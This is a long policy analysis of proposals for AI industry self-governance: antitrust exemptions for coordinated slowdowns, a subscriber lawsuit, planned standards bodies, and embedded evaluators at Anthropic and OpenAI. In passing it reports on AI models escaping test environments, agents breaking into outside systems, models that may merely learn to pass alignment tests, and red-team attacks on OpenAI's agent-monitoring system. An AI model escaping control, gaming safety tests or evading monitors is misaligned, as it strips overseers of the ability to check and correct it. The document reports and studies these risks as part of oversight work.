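In both cases, reducing the risk must be the "exclusive purpose", which the bill defines as allowing no more than an insubstantial part for other purposes. A company that receives information must use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. So if company B received a jailbreak and passed it to its sales team to embarrass company A, B would lose its protection.

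The protection is an affirmative defense, so someone can still sue, and the company then has to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. This could mean years of legal costs and handing over internal emails. A pause would probably help one signatory commercially, if only by preserving its lead. That benefit alone wouldn't defeat the defense, because the test concerns purpose, but the defense might fail if an email showed employees celebrating the benefit.

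Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had offered a similar text for the House defense bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers nearly the same risks but gives enforcers more power.

| | Schiff–Banks bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delays | Coordinate, or make agreements, to delay or limit AI | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting AI |
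| Who receives notice | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | The attorney general and the FTC |
| What lets enforcers step in | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or the attorney general shows that their actions are likely to increase the risks overall | The attorney general or the FTC determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive |
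| Who decides | A court | Initially, the agency itself |

The difference in the first row could matter a great deal. The Senate bill expressly protects an agreement to delay. Latta's wording protects discussion of such an agreement, and a plaintiff could argue that it doesn't protect the agreement itself. The differences in the last two rows make his version riskier for companies, since a new attorney general or FTC majority could remove the immunity by taking a different view of an old arrangement.

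The Senate bill works fairly well for the invented pause clause. A model that escapes from its test environment fits the fourth risk, because its developer can no longer contain it. It is less clear whether one notice at signing would cover a pause that begins eight months later, or whether the companies would have to file again when a model fails. Filing both times would be the cautious course. The bill would not cover a slowdown meant to protect jobs or one aimed at chatbots that harm teenagers.

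Both texts include a clause clarifying that sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but the clause doesn't apply to the part about delays. If the five signatories agreed not to sell computing power to a sixth developer that refused to pause, that would be a boycott. But it would also limit AI development, so the signatories could argue that the exemption covers it. Congress could close this gap by applying the clause to both kinds of cooperation.

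Neither text requires companies to wait for approval after giving notice. Both keep the notice secret from the public, so customers might never learn that several companies had agreed to withhold a model. Some secrecy is sensible when the danger is a specific weakness, but a short public statement naming the companies taking part in a pause and its review date would reveal little to an attacker.

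The sponsors have presented the proposal mainly as protection against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) lists the main provisions without mentioning agreements to delay or limit AI. Many of the supporters it quotes, including Google, also focus on sharing threat information. One of them, Gail Slater, who formerly headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, calls the exemption well crafted. Supporters of the bill therefore do not necessarily support a slowdown.

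In the same release, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues instead that companies lose an excuse for staying silent if they can share information about threats without legal risk. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. This concern is plausible even if most sharing is already lawful, because a cautious lawyer may advise against sharing that carries a small chance of a very large lawsuit.

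The exemption's place in the annual defense bill was uncertain in early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, but the Senate had not debated its defense bill by early November. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House bill would also update the 2015 cyber-sharing Act to define AI, but that change wouldn't authorize companies to delay anything.

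According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers were still arguing on 1 December over what to put in the final text, and restrictions on chip exports were getting most of the attention. It was unclear whether either exemption would be included. If neither is, the sponsors will have to start again in January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes over.

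### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

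Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs, who don't claim to have secret documents, treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies of the other companies' leaders as acceptance.

The plaintiffs also use the companies' own statements about antitrust law against them. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of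 intent.

This argument is clever but not entirely fair, since a careful company also asks about the law before doing something harmless. If courts treated such questions as proof of guilt, companies would have a reason not to ask.

The public replies are weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman endorsed a goal but named no limit. Musk agreed with Amodei but predicted that research was unlikely to slow, which is hard to read as a promise to slow it. Lehane's remark is more damaging because it establishes direct contact. But the companies may have spent those weeks discussing tests or security, and a court will want to know what they discussed. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible, before they can demand internal documents.

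The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. They sued less than a week after the alleged agreement, and Google and Anthropic both released new models in the following two months. The companies' individual pauses may have delayed other models, but the plaintiffs would have to connect those delays to a joint decision.

The plaintiffs have a stronger case on motives. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. They don't allege that the companies' safety fears are fake, and they don't need to, because sincere fear would be a poor defense if they can prove an agreement to slow down.

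The complaint appears to be the latest reported step in the case. The companies would normally respond by asking the judge to dismiss it. The exemption proposed in Congress probably wouldn't help them, because neither draft expressly covers past conduct and both require notice before a coordinated delay begins.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least permit their discussions, while OpenAI acted as though it needed no permission. These positions are compatible if they concern different conversations. Two companies comparing ways to keep agents inside a test environment are probably safe under the rule of reason, but they lose that safety if they start discussing how many months each will wait before its next training run. People who know each other and share a fear can easily drift from the first topic to the second in a single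 meeting, so the companies need a written agenda and a lawyer with the authority to end the call.

The request became broader, or at least others began to describe it that way. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep competitors out. Trump had already dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*.

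PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that regulators, lawmakers and smaller technology companies share some of this suspicion and worry that a waiver could strengthen the largest developers. Suppose the leaders agree that nobody may release a model above a certain capability without passing tests that cost $50 million. A company with $40 billion in revenue could easily afford the tests, but a start-up with $100 million would spend half its money on testing one release. The leaders could benefit from this agreement even if they sincerely believed in the tests.

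The suspicion is a good argument against a broad waiver, but a weaker one against protecting warnings, which help a small company at least as much as a large one if the small company is allowed to receive them. Congress could give standing protection to sharing information about attacks, but require each agreement to delay to be approved by an official who has heard from customers and smaller developers. If approvals expired after six months, companies would also find it harder to make an emergency measure permanent.

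Public authorities could instead set the pace themselves. If Congress enacted the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November, the companies would not need to agree on a delay. They could campaign for the law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. A legislated wait would also answer the plaintiffs' complaint that private companies have no right to decide how much competition is safe.

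An exemption would let companies act before Congress agrees on such a law. Neither draft has an end date. If the exemption expired after two or three years, the companies would have to explain what they had used it for when they sought to renew it.

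## Setting up a body to run the arrangement

An antitrust exemption would let developers cooperate, but someone would still have to collect the warnings, choose the tests and notice when a member stops taking part. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) already does a little of this, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would do more. Six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and ten companies and several governments have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security.

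### Four candidates

| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (planned) | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six American companies | Three founders; wider membership undecided | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Six governments, ten companies, four civil society groups |
| Funding | The members | Not announced | Each company pays for its own controls and auditor | No common budget announced |
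| Powers | Passes on warnings and writes guidance | Would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | No body of its own; officials meet the companies | None yet |
| Independence | Low: it answers to its members | No government oversight; outsiders considered as leaders | Low: companies hire their own auditors | Governments and civil society take part |
| Sanctions | None published | Not set out | None in law | None announced |

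Amazon and Meta joined the FMF in 2024, a year after the other four members founded it. The founders opened membership to companies that develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, but left the FMF to define a frontier model. Its staff and working information-sharing agreement make it a sensible place to report a jailbreak, but it is badly placed to punish its members because they fund it.

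The Paris call has the broadest membership. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on 9 November. The companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to shut the models down. The signatories also agreed to put non-sensitive test results in a public repository, using standard formats. Outsiders could then compare developers, which they cannot do through the FMF's private channel.

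The US Treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting, but BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The Accord is narrower but has dates attached. After a meeting with the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced these milestones, which CNA (2026) lists:

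- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. It also announces a process for controls that stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

These steps are useful, and outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have announced them. But the six companies could meet every milestone using six different standards, and the list doesn't require auditors to share their findings with anyone else. The Accord is therefore closer to a set of separate promises than to a system for sharing information between developers.

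### The planned Standards Authority

The idea for the authority came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in July 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a federally overseen body with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, review would be required to release a model in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported support well beyond Google, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

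The plan no longer includes a federal overseer. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

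The body is best treated as a plan until one of its founders says that it has opened. News reports have variously described the companies as exploring, planning and creating it, but OpenAI's own statements don't announce a launch. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to work with other developers on "building a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". Six days later OpenAI said it was working on Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

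李 reports that the planned authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Possible leaders include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, though the group hadn't approached everyone on its list.

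Having too many bodies is also a risk, because a company that dislikes one body's test can point to its good standing with another. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026) reported that the Ditchley Foundation published another set of principles on 4 December, as the major AI companies gathered in Britain. In 李's account, someone who had worked with the FMF made the blunter criticism that companies and policymakers sometimes create an institution in response to public worry.

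### What FINRA can do to a broker

The three companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a body that an industry runs or funds and that can discipline its members. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes rules for US brokers, licenses them, monitors the markets and resolves disputes, and that its members' fees fund this work.

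FINRA has power over firms because the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. If examiners find, for example, that a broker has been trading needlessly in customers' accounts to earn commissions, a FINRA panel hears the case and can fine the firm, bar the people responsible from the industry, or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can cancel the penalty. It also approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect and can rewrite them.

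This supervision helps make FINRA's powers lawful as well as acceptable. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If Congress made developers join an AI body but put no public agency above it, a developer facing expulsion would have a good argument against it in court.

Supervisors can miss wrongdoing. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. The SEC missed it too, despite repeated tips.

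An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and can survive losing any one of them. If three founders paid equal shares of an AI body's budget, a founder unhappy with a test result could take away a third of the money by leaving. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes that each company commit money and model access together for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one. The access would include models that the company uses only internally.

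### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry shows that a small group can police itself without a law requiring companies to join. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident, and all of them belong to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each site and watches people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but tells chief executives how their plants compare.

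The ratings also affect what operators pay for insurance. Operators buy much of their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Since the policyholders pay for each other's losses, each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

Peer pressure still has limits. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who recounts the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO's ability to persuade depends heavily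 on having the regulator behind it.

Safety at American plants improved greatly under this system. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the regulator tightened its rules over the same period, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

| Source of force | FINRA | INPO | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
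| Leaving is very costly | Yes, by law | Yes, through insurance | Not so far |
| A public regulator stands behind it | Yes, and can overrule it | Yes, and can close a plant | No |
| Bad conduct costs money | Fines and lost business | Higher premiums | Nothing announced |
| Regular inspections | Yes | Yes, with staff from other plants | Undecided |
| One member's failure threatens the rest | Sometimes | Strongly | Fairly strongly |
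| Members can share methods cheaply | Partly | Yes, especially in the early years | Only some methods |

In INPO's early decades, most operators were local monopolies that could pass costs on to their customers, so an engineer could show a neighboring company how to prevent a fire without losing business to it. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting expert from a rival would learn things that the rival could use. The authority would probably have to use only its own staff as inspectors, and they would need to wait a long time after leaving before taking a job with a developer.

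Insurance is hard to copy as a source of pressure because a higher premium would be small relative to a large AI company's revenue. Suppose a company with revenue of $40 billion pays $100 million for insurance, and a bad rating raises the premium by 20%. The extra $20 million is 0.05% of its revenue, which is unlikely to make it delay a product. Being refused insurance would matter far more, but only if the company needed insurance to operate.

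Trout therefore favors a legal mandate to insure against catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover the few leading developers. The mandate would rule out "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because they transfer no risk to an outside party that might object to it. Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, and in Trout's model insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat, but he also concludes that a suitable insurer is unlikely to appear on its own.

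### A chemical industry program without sanctions

The best evidence on voluntary commitments comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, which committed members to codes of practice in areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Members assessed their own progress. In the first decade, the association didn't require outside checks or expel anyone for failing to follow the codes.

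In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the program's members had improved faster than chemical companies outside it. They used figures from 1987 to 1996 on the toxic emissions that American plants have to report to the Environmental Protection Agency, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. Because large plants and certain kinds of production naturally pollute more, King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with what its size and industry would predict.

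Members had not improved faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they had improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that, without explicit sanctions, such a program attracts companies that want the good reputation without doing the work.

Companies chose whether to join, so a slower improvement might reflect the kind of company that joined rather than the program. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of data from 1988 to 2001. They found that members' plants produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the program. In a companion study, however, they found Responsible Care had reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds.

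A likely explanation is that companies have their own reasons to follow good advice about explosions, which destroy their plants and injure their workers, while neighbors breathe most of the pollution. If the same is true in AI, a voluntary body could do a lot to prevent the theft of models but much less to stop customers from misusing them against strangers. An agent that escapes from a test falls in between, since it can damage both its developer and outsiders.

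Sanctions also affect who joins. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programs and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped keep out the worst polluters. The FMF and the Paris call now resemble Responsible Care in its first decade, because companies make commitments but face no announced penalty for neglecting them. The Accord adds outside auditors, which Responsible Care began to require only in the mid-2000s, but a company that ignores its auditor faces no fixed consequence.

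### The charge of entrenchment

A body with real sanctions raises the opposite worry, that its founders would use them against smaller rivals. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and who gets to take part. Cohere signed the Paris call two months later alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits his stated objection, although signing a declaration without sanctions carries little risk.

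Besides the cost of the tests, new rules would require lawyers and security teams, which the largest developers already have, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out. A rule can also favor one way of doing business. If a standard requires a company to monitor every user and be able to switch its model off, a developer that sells access through its own servers can comply, but an open-weight developer can't, because people run its models on their own computers. This can happen without the founders intending it, because they will naturally write down the precautions they already take.

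Lehane replies that safety rules should apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier, not to start-ups or researchers far behind it. He also warns against turning safety policy into a policy on open models. He was writing mainly about federal law, but a private authority could follow the same principle. It would begin with the companies whose agents have already broken into other organizations' systems, so it would be hard to call the arrangement an attack on small competitors. Gomez has an interest too, because lighter rules would help his company catch up.

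The exemption spares a start-up the costs of complying now, but the start-up may have to comply later, just as its model becomes good enough to compete, under rules the body's founders wrote without it. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers are expected to fall outside the first round of assessments but could come under the standards once their models reach the threshold. It is reasonable to exempt these developers from the tests, but they should have a say in writing the tests from the start.

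### Seats, members and thresholds

FINRA limits its members' influence by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. A bare majority may not be enough, because on a board of 11 with six outsiders, five industry members who vote together need to persuade only one outsider. They would have to persuade four if a new rule also needed a majority of the outsiders. Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members' interests can drift over time, so the authority should publish their shareholdings and ban them from taking jobs with developers for a few years.

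ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further and proposes that a government authority ultimately set the standards, though developers could advise on them. The advocacy group argues that companies that may benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose separating the funding. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the definition of a safe model, and public-interest institutions would carry out the tests. A similar conflict of interest preceded the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. Enough neutral funding would be hard to find, since even CAISI has very little.

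Foreign governments may not accept an American industry body's verdict. In September more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation, according to *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* in The Straits Times. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. This would give those governments some reason to recognize the results, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that wants the final decision.

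Open membership is easiest when the work is writing standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a process open to industry, government, academia and civil society. Consensus among so many people is slow, so the process is better suited to setting the format of an incident report than to maintaining a hacking test that needs new questions every month. An authority could let any affected developer help write the standards without also sending it working jailbreaks.

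The authority would also hold information that foreign spies want, because it could see unreleased models from every leading developer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which findings are public, which are confidential to the developer and which are classified. Otherwise, they expect officials to classify more and more. Smaller developers could then be bound by tests whose results they weren't allowed to see.

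A threshold based on capability is fairer than one based on a company's size, because a small developer's model can be dangerous too. Testing small developers' models needn't be expensive. If 40 small developers each took a $50,000 screening test, and two of their models did well enough at hacking to need full examinations at $5 million each, the total would be $12 million. If the leading companies had combined revenue of $120 billion, a levy of 0.01% would cover that, and start-ups would not have to pay for the tests. For an open-weight model, the examination should cover what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, since anyone who downloads it can try to remove them. The developer would have to show that the model remained below the danger threshold, but would not have to promise to switch it off.

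The hardest problem may be timing. In practice, the founders will have to write the first standards before there is a full board. Those standards could expire after a year unless the full board readopts them, with a majority of its outside members in favor. The founders could then start quickly, but a rule that mainly protected them would last beyond the first year only with support from people who gain nothing from it.

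## Checking compliance and responding to breaches

Even if a standards body writes sensible rules, it may not know whether its members follow them. Its ability to find out depends on what evidence a breach leaves and who holds that evidence.

### What a breach leaves behind

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Who holds it | How soon it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a serious flaw | An internal report dated long before the warning | The company's safety staff | Months later, if a rival finds the same flaw; often never |
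| Test a model before release | A missing report, or test logs dated after the launch | Anyone can see a missing report; the company holds the logs | On launch day for a missing report; much later for a careless test |
| Report an incident on time | Alerts and messages older than the report | The company and the victim | Days to months |
| Stop a training run | Job records, electricity use, newly saved copies of the model | The company, its cloud provider and any embedded evaluator | Hours for insiders; perhaps never for outsiders |
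| Give safety research a share of computing power | Allocation records | A few managers and engineers | When one of them talks |
| Admit outside evaluators | The evaluators' account of their access | The evaluators | Within weeks |

In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, later claimed that the company had not kept this commitment. Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% for "safety measures", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they had no records of how the computing power was allocated, and "safety measures" can cover far more than one team's research.

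A promise is better if keeping it produces evidence. For example, "we will share serious flaws promptly" leaves nothing to check. If each company instead signs a monthly list of the serious flaws it has found, with dates, a missing list is itself a breach. Submitting a false list is also riskier than staying silent, because the people who found the flaws can tell it is false.

Some promises are too vague for anyone to check, however much access they have. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. An evaluator can confirm that a training run stopped on a given day, but whether a model is safe is still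 a matter of judgment. For claims about safety, it is more useful to publish the evidence so that other researchers can dispute the conclusion.

### METR moves in at Anthropic

Under Amodei's September pledge, embedded evaluators verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work under these terms.

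Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic can still share those details after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

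METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

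These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier for now.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would take part in a pilot. The tasks and limits below come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. (Mowshowitz is the newsletter writer thezvi.)

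| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitoring again | The first phase covers one run and is narrower than METR had proposed |
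| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

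The rule about conversations matters most for catching a breach. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumors and still gives readers a hint that something is missing. But it also gives the company being examined a great deal of control over the evidence that is hardest to find in a database.

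The engineer would also have to feel safe talking. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, an approved list won't make its staff much more candid while they have that fear.

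Mowshowitz welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right so far. Anthropic has come much closer to that standard with METR, although its other evaluators have terms more like those at OpenAI.

### Who pays, and who can end it

METR takes no payment for this work, though its *Featured Research* discloses that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. By contrast, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in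 which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In OpenAI's case, Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover worth more than $5 billion. That suggests some independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show what central payment alone would achieve. AI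 developers could copy all of them by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators and recheck some of their results.

METR's independence is disputed for reasons other than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

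METR's record is better than this suggests, and people with friends at AI companies can evidently still report weaknesses there. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument in an Anthropic risk report about catastrophic risk from models that automate research. It also published an updated review, in which it anticipated changes to the public version of the report. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

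The shortage of staff is a more serious problem. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, with six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Gyges is also right that a company can remove its evaluator. A bank can't expel a government examiner, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, and Apollo's expires after four months. A contract could set a two-year term, require 90 days' notice and let a departing evaluator publish a final statement. These terms wouldn't prevent a company from removing its evaluator, but they would make the removal visible.

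Legal authority isn't enough either. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to examine its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks where they were stationed. Rotating evaluators every year or two would reduce this danger, but it would also remove people who had just learned where to look.

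For an agreement between developers, an evaluator also needs permission to share some information about one developer with the others. METR keeps its Anthropic team separate even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI learns about the other through METR's presence at both. The agreement could have each evaluator send all members a short monthly statement saying only whether the company it evaluates is within the agreed limits.

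### Audits and whistleblowers

A periodic audit is cheaper than an embedded team and makes it easier for auditors to keep their distance from the company, but it gives the company time to prepare. Suppose a company has falsified 8 of its 400 test records. An auditor who checks 20 at random has a 34% chance of finding at least one false record, and checking 100 raises the chance to 90%. Checking only the records on file won't reveal a training run that the company never recorded, but embedded evaluators may come across it because they see the daily work around it.

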